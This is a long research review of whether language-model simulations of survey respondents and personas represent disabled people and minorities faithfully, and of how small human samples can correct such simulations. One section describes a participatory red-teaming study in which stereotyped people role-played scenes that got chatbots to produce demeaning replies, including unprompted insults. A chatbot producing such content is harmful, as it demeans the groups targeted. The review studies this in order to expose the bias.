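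The correlation did improve, which can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two applicants with the same demographic details rate the fairness of a recorded interview at 1 and 3. Twins with only those details might both answer 2, while full twins might answer 2 and 4. Every twin is one point off, but only the full twins show which applicant found the interview less fair. An employer could use such a ranking to decide whom to talk to first, but with a correlation of 0.2 it would be only slightly better than a random order, because the twins' answers account for only 4% of the variation in people's answers.

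The twins' average answer was off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. Race was one of the 14 demographic details in this analysis, but Peng and colleagues do not name it among the main patterns, so it is unclear whether twins represent all ethnic groups equally well. The revised study by Park and colleagues found only small gaps by education and income, so the uneven accuracy may depend on the model or the questions.

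Some of the twins' errors could hide harm. Their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they were based on, and rated online ad targeting as less intrusive. On questions with a correct answer, the twins also tended to give it when people did not. A real applicant may not know that she can ask for more time, while her twin gives answers that reflect this knowledge and favor the software. An employer who consulted the twin would probably underestimate the harm.

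### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each study calculates correlation. Park and colleagues compared all of one person's answers with her twin's, while Peng and colleagues compared everyone's answers to a single question with their twins' answers. If nearly everybody likes holidays and dislikes queues, a model that predicts this for everyone will match each person's pattern of answers well, even if it captures nothing about how one person differs from another.

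The questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks about background and long-debated issues, which a life-story interview is likely to touch on. Park and colleagues found that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four more. Many of the 19 later studies used new materials that had little to do with the 500 earlier questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles and on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, but its correlation stayed below 0.29 because the profiles didn't contain much information about those questions.

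The type of information seems to matter more than the amount. Removing 80% of each interview lowered accuracy on the General Social Survey only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Even a 100-page life story might not help a model predict how an applicant would react to a countdown timer if she never discussed timed speech.

A better model may also explain some of the improvement in the 2026 revision. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1 overall. But those are 2025 models, and the strongest current ones might do better on the same studies.

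Three of the four experiments in Verasight's report on digital twins give further reason to doubt that more information always helps. In one, Verasight added respondents' voting history and their opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs, and used a newer model. The simulated vote for Congress became more accurate, but the estimate of Trump's approval rating got worse. In another, which covered 52 mostly non-political questions, the average error was 14.5 points.

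To build THESEUS, described in the previous section, Verasight took 1,000 people's records from census data and guessed each person's party, ideology and past vote using statistical models trained on about 15,000 past survey respondents. THESEUS came within about two points of real polls on the vote for Congress and on Trump's approval, but missed by 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. A question about a new AI interview is more like the Venezuela question than the Trump one, because the model can't have learned from years of published polls on it. The simulated people are also not digital twins in the strict sense, because nobody knows the real opinions of the people in the census records, so nobody can check the simulated answers one person at a time.

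### What a real profile is good for

These studies add information and measure what happens, but they don't show whether the model uses it as information about a person or just as a label. *Necessary for What?*, published in November 2026, was designed to separate the two. Its researchers used 1,000 respondents to a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 American respondents to an international survey on national identity. For each question, the model saw eight of the respondent's answers to other questions, and usually a demographic profile as well. The researchers varied the profile in three ways:

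- Whose it was: the respondent's own, or that of another respondent chosen at random.
- Where it came from: the survey's records, census data, or a collection of invented personas.
- How many fields it had: from 15 down to 4.

They tested eleven open models on both surveys and three commercial models on the Pew survey. For comparison, they trained a simple statistical model on other respondents' answers, using the same profiles and the same eight earlier answers. The table shows results for the median open model on the Pew survey.

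| Purpose of the simulated answers | Effect of adding the respondent's own profile | Effect of adding a random respondent's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting one person's answer | Error falls by 3% | No improvement |
| Estimating the whole population's answers | Error falls by less than 1 point, from a starting level of 22 points or more | About the same as with the real profile |
| Comparing groups | Share of real differences reproduced rises from 22.6% to 41.8% | Share falls to 11.6% |

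A simulated difference between two groups counted as reproduced if it was at least 5 points, statistically clear and in the right direction. Only this third purpose gained much from the real profile. A developer who only wants the overall result has little reason to give a model anyone's personal details, although the overall results were poor either way.

When the researchers expanded an invented persona from four fields to nine, with details such as occupation and city, the errors for the population and for subgroups rose above the errors with no profile. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that richer persona descriptions skewed simulated results in a progressive direction.

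The random profiles also let the researchers test where the group differences came from. In reality, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. With randomly assigned profiles, the simulated answers differed by 51 points between people assigned the higher income and those assigned the lower one, but by only 2 points when the researchers grouped the same answers by people's actual incomes. The model had answered according to the assigned income, and each person's eight real answers hardly affected the difference.

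#### Circumstances and attitudes

Answering from a label works fairly well for people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, which follow closely from income, age and education. The typical language model reproduced 76% of the real group differences in circumstances, but only 22% of those in attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality. The statistical model reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes. The same profiles and earlier answers were therefore enough to reproduce most of the differences in attitudes, at least for a method that could learn from other people's answers to the question.

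Black respondents, for example, were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a priority for the federal government. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though each profile stated the person's race.

The worst results were for religion and ethnic origin. On the Pew survey, the typical model preserved 63% of the size of religious differences in circumstances, but none for attitudes. On the survey about national identity, differences by ethnic origin almost disappeared. Almost half of the ethnic differences that the models did produce were in the wrong direction, compared with about one in nine of all differences. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models predicted that atheists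 would be more likely to say so. Larger models did better, but even the best reproduced only about 60% of the Pew differences.

The better result for circumstances seems to contradict Ratto, who found that models erased group differences in people's experiences and access to services. The results probably differ because a label is more informative about some circumstances than others. Someone's income is a good predictor of whether she owns stocks, but how a form that times out or a speech recognizer that garbles an answer affects her depends on how the system works. Most harms from a new AI system depend on the system in this way.

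This study also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate group differences. It measured the probability a model gave to each possible answer, whereas Pew took one answer from each twin. Suppose a model gives every member of a group a 60% chance of saying yes. If each twin gives the most likely answer, 100% of them say yes, so two researchers using these different methods could draw opposite conclusions from the same model.

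### Checking before trusting a twin

*Necessary for What?* proposes an audit that an organization can run on questions people have already answered. In outline, it works like this:

1. List the results the simulation is supposed to produce, such as an overall figure or a comparison between two groups, and decide how accurate each must be.
2. Simulate the known answers three times: with earlier answers only, with each person's own profile, and with profiles shuffled among respondents.
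3. Sort the answers from the shuffled run by people's real groups and then by the labels they were given. If the group differences appear mainly in the second sorting, the model is answering from the label. Compare this with a statistical model trained on the same data.
4. For each trait and type of question, count the real group differences that the simulation reproduces, misses and reverses.
5. Of the versions that are accurate enough, use the one that reveals the least about people. If none is accurate enough for a comparison, a small sample of new human answers may help to correct it.

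The third step is the most valuable, because the usual validation check can't show whether a model is basing its answers on the label. An employer could shuffle the label "has a stutter" among the twins of 200 applicants. If the complaints about time limits moved with the label, they would reflect what the model associates with stuttering, not what these applicants had said.

The audit is limited as a way to anticipate harm because it uses old questions and needs enough people in each group. A model may rely on labels even more when a question is new and less related to the person's earlier answers. With only 12 applicants who stutter, the employer could confirm only very large differences. The researchers left out many comparisons of small groups for this reason, and they warn that the models may represent such groups even worse.

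### Groups that nobody has interviewed

Unlike an invented persona, a digital twin requires a real member of the group, which removes much of the reason for simulating people who are hard to recruit. Once an employer has found an applicant who stutters and has two hours with her, it can ask her directly what might go wrong in the job interview. A twin saves effort only if the employer wants to ask many more questions later. Park and colleagues, who paid participants $60 for the research interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, likewise recommend rich profiles mainly for simulations that will serve many purposes.

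The method of collecting data can exclude people too. In Park and colleagues' study, an AI system interviewed participants aloud in English. If it had trouble understanding stuttered speech, as many speech systems do, people who stutter might give up or end up with garbled transcripts. The twins would then leave out the same people the hiring screener fails. A developer could instead build simulated people from census records and statistical guesses, as Verasight did, but that requires a survey that recorded who stutters and what they think.

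Detailed profiles also expose the people they describe. In the Pew data, four demographic fields singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and all twelve together singled out 90%. Removing names does little to protect anyone, and a two-hour life story would presumably be even easier to trace. If the model belongs to an outside company, that company also receives the data. European law gives special protection to information about religion and ethnic origin, the two traits for which the models' errors were largest. *Necessary for What?* points out that the people who bear the privacy risk are also the ones portrayed least faithfully.

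The risk is greater when the organization building the twin also decides whether to hire the person. An applicant may have good reason not to tell an employer about a disability, and a detailed account of how it affects her work could be used against her. It would help if an independent organization held the transcripts. Park and colleagues, for instance, offer open access only to combined results and require a review before researchers can use individual responses.

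Consent is harder to solve. The Pew respondents agreed to take a survey, not to have a model answer new questions in their place. Even someone who knowingly agrees to have a digital twin can't foresee everything people will ask it. For example, an applicant's twin will answer a question about how often she hides her stutter at work, even if she would decline to.

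## What affected people and those close to them notice

An invented persona, unlike a digital twin, has no real person to compare it with. The closest check is to show it to people who know the kind of life it describes and ask what is wrong with it. These studies are small, often with ten to twenty people, but participants can raise problems that no survey question or rating scale covers.

### Personas of people with Down syndrome

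*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines Persona-L, a tool that lets designers chat with simulated people who have Down syndrome. Before each answer, the tool looks up relevant passages in a collection of public accounts, which should keep the model closer to the facts. The researchers recruited ten people through personal contacts, referrals, LinkedIn and Reddit. Seven were parents or siblings of someone with Down syndrome, and the others were a teacher, an occupational therapist and a special education assistant. Each created three personas (for family, school and work), talked with one at length, and pointed out anything that seemed stereotyped.

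The most common complaint was that the persona was too cheerful. "Everything has an exclamation point," one caregiver said, and others noticed that the persona never mentioned a struggle or a bad day. The caregivers thought the idea that people with Down syndrome are always happy was harmful, even though it sounds kind, because it denies people with Down syndrome ordinary emotions. A persona that is always cheerful is also less useful for anticipating harm, since it will probably not complain about a product.

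The persona also spoke too well. Its answers were long and followed a pattern of answer, reason and follow-up question. The teacher pointed out that many people with Down syndrome lack the breath control for long sentences. A developer who tested a voice assistant on this persona would give it much easier input than many real users would.

Participants found the facts more accurate. They recognized the visual schedules, the checklists and the love of pop music. One said a recommendation was the right advice, though nobody with Down syndrome would ever put it that way. Another thought the answers came from websites about the condition. One would expect this pattern from a model that has learned mostly from outsiders' descriptions.

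One of the stereotypes came from the age options designers could choose, not from the language model. The oldest persona they could create was 40, because the collected accounts covered people aged 10 to 40. Participants took this limit as a sign of the outdated belief that people with Down syndrome die young. A better language model wouldn't fix this, because designers still couldn't select an older age.

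Wu and colleagues had also built an automatic stereotype detector. It scored almost perfectly on test sentences about Down syndrome, but GPT-4 had written most of the examples, and in actual use the detector flagged neutral sentences. It also classifies one sentence at a time, so it can miss patterns across sentences. A line such as "I love music!" is not a stereotype by itself, and the caregivers noticed the cheerfulness only because it ran through the whole conversation.

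None of the ten participants had Down syndrome. Caregivers notice things that a designer would miss, but they also make assumptions. One said that only a "very high functioning" person could work in customer service, and another doubted that her brother and her clients were good advocates for themselves. A waiter or a campaigner with Down syndrome might call both remarks stereotypes. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that caregivers report accurately on quality of life, and some people with Down syndrome can't take part in an interview. But the study included none of those who can, so it can't show which of the caregivers' corrections they would accept.

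### Interviewing a model

*Simulacrum of Stories* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) had a firmer basis for comparison, because its participants brought transcripts of interviews they had done with real people, such as ride-hailing drivers, older adults and Black video creators. The 19 participants were researchers in the United States, mostly academics, recruited through social media, email, online forums and flyers. Each wrote a persona for GPT-4 and spent 30 to 45 minutes interviewing it about the same subject as their original interviews.

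At first, many people were surprised by how much the simulated answers matched real ones. Those about care homes mentioned residents' lack of control over their routines, as real older people had. The differences emerged over several exchanges.

| What real interviews contained | Example | What the model tended to give |
|---|---|---|
| Particular events | A driver's car broke down on a Saturday evening | General concerns, such as an "unsafe neighborhood" |
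| Disagreement with the question | Some drivers said the app told them all they needed to know about their work history | Answers that accepted the question's premise |
| Practices that people admit only later | On the fourth day, therapists said they do separate people with dementia from others | The recommended practice |
| One side's view | Workers described being managed by an algorithm | Workers' complaints mixed with benefits that managers believe in |

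The therapists' admission matters most for anticipating harm, because harm often comes from what people actually do with a system, whatever the official policy is. A simulated recruiter may explain that a person reviews every recorded interview, while a real one might admit, once she trusts the person interviewing her, that nobody watches the videos with low scores.

The model's agreeableness causes the opposite problem. If an employer asks a simulated applicant what was unfair about the interview, the model will probably name something, whereas a real applicant might say it was fine.

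One researcher compared two simulated students who had been admitted to an elite university. When the prompt gave no demographic details, the student had plenty of resources and a supportive family. When it described a low-income Latina from Texas, the answers focused on what her community lacked and overlooked its strengths. Another researcher tried to avoid such assumptions by writing a long description, but the model repeated the description back to him.

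The researchers making the comparison knew they were interviewing a model, and most were skeptical beforehand. The suggested prompt also instructed the model to give "detailed, non-generic responses", which probably explains some of the complaints about length. Some of the criticism applies to human samples too. One researcher realized that by recruiting through social media, she had also missed people who are rarely online.

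GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same complaints persist. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, published in October 2026, researchers again found the simulated answers plausible but unsurprising. They also found the simulated interviewees unusually articulate and cooperative, while real ones may be brief or cautious and need several follow-up questions.

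### Reading about oneself

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants read ChatGPT's text about a non-binary person, a woman, a man and "a person". They objected that the non-binary character was defined almost entirely by a struggle over gender, which one participant called "depersonalizing". They were divided about the text on "a person", but some pointed out that it left non-binary people out. A model may therefore reduce people to their identity when the prompt names it and leave them out when it doesn't.

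Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, studied the advice that models give to autistic people. They turned 12 stereotypes about autism into everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. They checked that the models' advice changed when the user claimed to have the stereotyped trait instead of its opposite. They then compared the advice given with and without a statement that the user was autistic. If both changes went in the same direction, the model was treating autistic users as if they had the trait.

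The researchers collected 345,000 answers from six older models. Most treated autistic users as introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance, and were more likely to tell them to avoid parties, confrontations, new experiences and dates.

These numbers show that the advice changes, but not whether the change is harmful. When Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic people, some found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilizing or worried that it would keep people from growing. A simulated autistic user who gave only one of these reactions would be wrong about many real autistic users.

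None of these studies asked Deaf or Indigenous people to compare simulated answers with their own. One researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study, who had interviewed Deaf people, said that how much detail they gave could depend on whether the interviewer seemed to know sign language. The real answers a simulation is supposed to match therefore depend partly on who is asking.

### What ten or twenty people can show

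A single credible objection is enough to show that a kind of error exists. If a share *p* of caregivers would notice a certain fault, the chance that at least one of *n* caregivers mentions it is:

Chance of hearing about it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one in ten caregivers would notice a fault, it has a 65% chance of coming up in a study of ten caregivers and an 88% chance in a study of twenty. The chances are probably lower when participants know each other, because they are more likely to notice the same things. Small studies are therefore good at finding common kinds of omission but will miss some rarer ones.

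Affected people and those close to them can't tell from a few conversations how often a model makes an error. The researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study averaged nine exchanges with the model, spread over two or three personas. A story missing from those conversations might have appeared in the next one. To measure how often it is missing, someone would have to run the same interview perhaps a hundred times and count, and people who know the life being simulated would have to tell them what to count.

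### Testing by people a stereotype targets

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, participants questioned chatbots themselves and tried to provoke harmful replies. The study concerned the stereotype that graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area are less capable. The researchers advertised in two online communities, one for professionals and one for students. From 117 volunteers, they chose 20 who had felt the effects of this prejudice. After a short training session, each participant spent 45 minutes with a chatbot, usually ChatGPT.

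Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They often based a scene on something they had experienced or feared. A private tutor who had heard that parents in one district hire only graduates of prestigious universities had the chatbot play such a parent. The chatbot added insults about the tutor's shabby looks and lack of confidence, neither of which the prompt had mentioned.

In many of the harmful replies, the harm was less obvious. Participants most often recorded replies that assumed regional graduates were inferior (35 times). In 27 cases, a reply described discrimination as a fact of life without criticizing it. Participants also objected to advice to overcome discrimination through personal effort, which an outsider could easily read as encouragement. Despite their experience, some participants who felt uncomfortable with a reply made themselves label it safe because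 it cited facts.

No outsiders did the same task, so the study can't show that members of the group find more harms than other people. The researchers cite an earlier study in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, but that study compared how severe people judged the harm to be, not how many harms they found.

### The emotional cost

Participants felt worse after the sessions. The researchers measured their feelings before and after, and report each change as an effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Distress rose by 1.08 and negative emotion by about 1.0. If the changes in distress were normally distributed, about 86% of participants would have become more distressed. Participants also became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and thought less of their group (0.47), though their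 personal self-esteem did not change significantly.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. One participant said that when the chatbot spoke, it felt as if the whole world were speaking. Another was ashamed of having to steer the chatbot toward calling people like him inferior.

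The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of insults aimed at one's own group from the effect of 45 minutes of unpleasant text. The researchers also didn't follow participants over time. Fourteen of the 20 wanted a longer session, and most were willing to take part again, so a developer who excluded them for their own good would be overruling them.

Even so, the harm to participants is the strongest argument for using simulation in place of people. A developer can run thousands of abusive conversations between models without hurting anyone. If those conversations reliably reveal a problem, it is hard to justify asking a person to sit through the abuse as well. Relying on participants also leaves people out. The researchers sensibly turned away seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma, but this probably excluded some of the people whom discrimination had hurt most.

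People could describe a few situations from experience, a model could produce hundreds of variations, and people could then judge only the chatbot's doubtful replies. They would have to read far less abuse. But the doubtful replies may be the most upsetting ones, since participants found it especially hard to dismiss prejudice that a chatbot presented as fact. The study also doesn't show whether provoking the replies or reading them did more harm.

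War or an epidemic can make interviews dangerous or slow. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) argues that simulated answers may then be better than none. The paper tests "Amina", a simulated refugee in a camp in Chad, based on reports, earlier surveys and cultural material about refugees from Sudan. Amina correctly answered 16 of 20 questions from four other surveys.

The simulation got 16 of 20 questions right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. More importantly, nobody asked aid workers the same questions. Their guesses are the likely alternative in an emergency, so if they also got 16 right, the simulation would add nothing.

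*The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a workshop where humanitarian workers, mediators and development experts objected that refugees can speak for themselves and that a simulation might play down their suffering. These critics were also speaking on refugees' behalf. Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organizations from Darfur review Amina, the simulated refugee, with the authority to approve or change it.

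### Showing the designer's assumptions

The tool *NeuroDivSim* avoids some of these problems because it simulates the task and does not speak as a neurodivergent person. In the researchers' example, a traveler books a hotel on a laptop in a noisy office. A language model turns this description into a list of steps and scores features such as reading demand, visual clutter and noise from 0 to 100. The designer then checks and corrects them, and the language model is not used after that.

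An ordinary program then works through the steps second by second, using one of three sets of assumptions about attention, reading and memory. One set is generic, and the other two draw on research about ADHD and dyslexia. In the example, the booking takes 373 seconds with the generic set, 399 with the ADHD set and 389 with the dyslexia set. The researchers chose the values behind these times by judgment, so the times are not predictions about real people. They are useful because a designer can trace each warning back to the step and assumption behind it, and then ask whether the assumption is right.

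An employer could examine a timed interview in the same way. Suppose the limit is 90 seconds and a fluent applicant needs 75 to give a good answer. An applicant who stutters can finish the same answer only if she needs no more than 15 extra seconds.

| Assumed extra time | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.5 seconds | She finishes |
| 20% | 90 seconds | She finishes with nothing to spare |
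| 40% | 105 seconds | The software cuts her off |

A chat persona might say only that the time limit was stressful. With the table, the employer knows to ask applicants who stutter how much extra time they need and how much that varies from day to day.

The researchers' pilot study looked at how ten prospective users used the tool. It didn't test whether neurodivergent people run into the problems the tool predicts. The tool also can't reveal a harm that its model doesn't represent. An applicant who stutters could correct the employer's estimate of the extra time she needs, but she might also say that she could finish in 90 seconds by avoiding the words she stutters on, and that this would make her answer worse.

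## Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

The small studies in the previous section used people to find faults in a simulation, but people's answers can also be used to measure how large a fault is. If an employer knows that simulated applicants rate the fairness of its interview one point too high on average, it can subtract the point. The simulated answers then don't need to be accurate, as long as some real people have answered the same question.

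*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this correction for any machine-learning system whose predictions are easy to produce but imperfect, with examples from protein research, astronomy and ecology. For averages, the correction is the same as what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the correction to language models that simulate participants. The design treats people's answers as the standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative.

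### The correction step by step

Suppose an employer wants to know how fair its 2,000 applicants find a recorded interview, on a scale from 1 to 5. The numbers here are invented.

1. The model answers as each of the 2,000 applicants, using details from their application forms. The average is 3.4.
2. The employer asks 100 applicants, chosen at random. Their real average is 2.6.
3. The simulated answers for those same 100 people average 3.5, so the mean gap between real and simulated answers is 2.6 − 3.5 = −0.9.
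4. The employer adds the gap to the first average: 3.4 − 0.9 = 2.5.

The result of 2.5 is slightly below the 2.6 that the 100 people gave, because the method adjusts for how they differ from applicants in general. In the simulation, these 100 were a little more positive (3.5 compared with 3.4). If every simulated rating were a point higher, both simulated averages would rise by a point and the result would still be 2.5.

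The people asked must be a random sample of the population whose profiles the model used, and the model must not have learned from their answers. Even then, the method is right only on average over many possible samples. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that it can't guarantee an unbiased result from any single sample.

### How much thirty people are worth

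The same calculation can give the simulation more or less influence, using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

Corrected average = real average of people asked + λ × (simulated average of everyone − simulated average of people asked)

With λ = 1, this is the procedure above. With λ = 0, it ignores the simulation. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that with the best λ and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the result is (1 − *r*²) times that of the people's average alone. Here *r* is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals. Since variance shrinks in proportion to sample size, *n* people are worth:

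Effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

The table applies this to 30 members of a minority. The margin of error is for a yes-or-no question that divides the group evenly.

| Correlation *r* | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or no simulation) | 30 | 17.9 points |
| 0.2 | 31 | 17.5 points |
| 0.3 | 33 | 17.1 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 15.5 points |
| 0.7 | 59 | 12.8 points |

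In the study by Peng and colleagues, digital twins built from more than 500 answers reached a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, using the simulation is equivalent to adding one person to the human sample.

Giving the simulation too much weight makes the estimate worse. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and simulated answers vary as much as real ones. With λ = 1, the estimate's variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times that of the human average, so using the simulation with 30 people is only as precise as averaging the answers of about 19 people without it. The best λ here is 0.2, but the employer has to estimate it from the same 30 people. If the true correlation is 0.3, a sample of 30 could easily give a correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the employer would hardly know whether the simulation was improving the estimate.

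A simulation can be accurate on average and still not help with correction. Suppose the model gives every applicant who stutters a 2, and their true average is 2. The average is right, but the scores don't show which applicants are more or less satisfied, so they can't reveal that the 30 people asked were unusually satisfied. Flattening therefore limits the correction even when it doesn't distort the average. A simulation that scores each person exactly one point too high is ideal for correction, even though every score is wrong.

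### Gains in published studies

Hullman and colleagues report a test of the mixed subjects design that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The simulated decisions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used a sample closer to what a developer could afford. They had 100 people's answers to each of three questions, one about what people had eaten in a day and two about their opinions, and tried four ways of simulating the rest. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, using census data for the profiles. They compared language models with conventional statistical models trained on survey answers.

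| Study | What the researchers estimated | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues' method, as reported by Hullman and colleagues | Influences on moral decisions | At most 13% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | Calorie intake and two opinions | 1% to 7% on average, depending on how they simulated answers; at most 14% |
| Ye and Yoganarasimhan | 68 questions on economic behavior; 133 from a political survey | About 4% and 2% |
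| Wei and Zhu | Opinions and health | 7% to 12% with conventional models; less with language models |

For a group of 30, these gains are equivalent to adding between zero and four people. In Ye and Yoganarasimhan's data, the best weight for the simulated answers was zero on 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, so the simulated answers did not help on those questions. With λ fixed at 1, Krsteski and colleagues' effective sample size fell by 32% to 43% on average, from 100 people to between 57 and 68.

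Krsteski and colleagues also report that the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86% without correction, depending on the method, and by 3% to 5% with the best weight. Nearly all of this improvement came from the human sample of 100 people. The weight on the simulation averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimate was mostly the human average, which is unbiased without any simulation.

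Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may predict individuals better. Their accuracy will still be limited, because people give different answers to the same question on different days. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has enough human answers to measure the simulation's error would be just as satisfied using those answers alone. An employer with 30 applicants who stutter probably would be, since finding two more such applicants is simpler than building a simulation and about as informative. But for a national health survey, a 5% gain could save hundreds of interviews.

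### When one correction serves everyone

A correction removes the simulation's average error across the people in the human sample. If most of them belong to the majority, the corrected estimate can be accurate for the population overall but wrong for a minority. In this invented example, 5% of applicants stutter, and the employer wants to know what share of applicants consider the time limit unfair.

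| | Applicants who don't stutter | Applicants who stutter | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share | 30% | 80% | 32.5% |
| Simulated share | 40% | 60% | 41% |
| Error before correction | +10 points | −20 points | +8.5 points |
| Share after subtracting 8.5 points from everyone | 31.5% | 51.5% | 32.5% |
| Error after correction | +1.5 points | −28.5 points | 0 |

The correction makes the overall figure exactly right but increases the error for applicants who stutter from 20 points to 28.5. The simulation had already understated their objections, and the correction lowered their figure further because everyone else objected less than the simulation predicted.

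Applying the same correction to every group leaves each group with its own error minus the overall error. This helps a group only if its error has the same sign as the overall error and is more than half as large. Checking this requires some human answers from the group. Reweighting the simulated applicants so that exactly 5% of them stutter doesn't correct the error for those who stutter, because it changes their share of the sample but not their answers.

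Krsteski and colleagues found that, in data on calorie intake, a shared correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Women were slightly more than half of the sample, so a shared correction can increase the error even for a large group. Women were the only one of the seven groups compared whose error grew, and the errors for Black and Mexican American participants fell by about 40%. A shared correction is often better than none, but the overall result doesn't show which groups it makes worse. They warn that when the human sample is sparse or unrepresentative, the method may correct toward the majority and leave errors for minorities uncorrected.

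### Giving each group its own correction

The obvious remedy is to measure the error separately for each group. In the example, an employer that asked enough applicants who stutter would find that the simulation's figure for them is 20 points too low and would add 20 points. The software package that van Loon and Kanopka (2026) describe in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* can already do something similar for experiments. It can give the simulation a different weight in each arm, for cases where the simulation predicts one arm better than the other.

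*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) offers some evidence that group-specific data help. It weights and combines the answers of several simulated respondents. Weights based on a subgroup's own answers gave more accurate results than weights based on the whole population, though in one comparison the error fell by only about 4%. How much a group gains depends on how far the simulation's error for that group differs from its error for everyone else.

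The drawback is that *n* in the formula becomes the number of people asked in that group. A random sample of 100 applicants would include about five who stutter. If 80% of applicants who stutter object to the time limit, an estimate from five people has a margin of error of roughly 35 points, larger than the 20-point error the employer is trying to correct. The employer would have to seek out more applicants who stutter, then give their answers less weight when estimating the figure for all applicants.

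The correlation also has to hold within the group, where it may be lower. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports correlations for a simulation that researchers had adapted using a small pilot survey.

| Respondents | Correlation between real and simulated answers | Gain in effective sample size by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,392 | 0.37 | 16% |
| 812 independents | 0.29 | 9% |
| 365 liberals | 0.22 | 5% |
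| 215 conservatives | 0.17 | 3% |

The overall correlation is higher than the correlation in any of the three groups, probably because the simulation partly captures how liberals and conservatives differ. Capturing that difference doesn't help estimate an average for conservatives alone. The problem would be worse for a model that answers mainly from the label "has a stutter", because it would give all applicants who stutter much the same answer and the correlation among them would be close to zero. The audit with shuffled profiles can detect this reliance on the label.

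#### Profiles and missing answers

"Unlimited simulated answers" means answers based on an unlimited number of real people's profiles. Running the model a thousand times on the same 30 applicants adds nothing, because the two simulated averages in the formula are then the same and cancel out. If the employer has details of 60 other applicants who stutter, a correlation of 0.5 makes the 30 people as informative as 36, rather than the 40 possible with unlimited profiles. Invented profiles are no substitute, because if they describe younger or more confident people than the real applicants, the method will wrongly adjust the human result for that difference. Census files can supply profiles for many groups, but only if the census recorded the relevant trait.

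Who answers the survey also matters. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, ran computer simulations in which people's willingness to respond depended on what they would have answered. Their correction method is more elaborate and was designed to handle missing responses, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of these runs. The hiring survey could easily have the same problem. An applicant who gave up when the timer ran out may never receive the survey, or may want nothing more to do with the employer. The people who do answer would then make both the interview and the simulation look better than they are.

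#### Deciding whom to ask

Simulated answers may be more useful for planning a survey than for adding to its results. Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on past surveys to predict which new questions a simulation would help with least, and assigned more human respondents to those. The ideal number of respondents for a question is proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction, so a question with four times as much remaining variance gets twice as many people. Planning and correction together reduced the squared error by about 11% in both datasets, mostly because of the planning.

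An employer could apply the same rule to groups by treating each group's average as a separate question. It would have to decide how much each group matters, because if it aims only for an accurate overall figure, it will interview few people from a group that makes up 5% of applicants. Krsteski and colleagues' results also suggest using most human answers for correction instead of training. When they divided 1,000 answers between the two, the error was lowest with 20% for training and 80% for correction.

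### Questions that nobody asked

All of these methods correct answers to questions already written, for groups already identified. The employer can correct the share of applicants who object to the time limit if the survey includes a question about it, but without a question about the labor of masking a disability, there are no real and simulated answers to compare. The methods therefore don't add harms that people name and a simulation misses, like those in the comparisons of harm lists. Similarly, if nobody recorded which applicants stutter, their answers and the simulation's error for them are averaged in with everyone else's.

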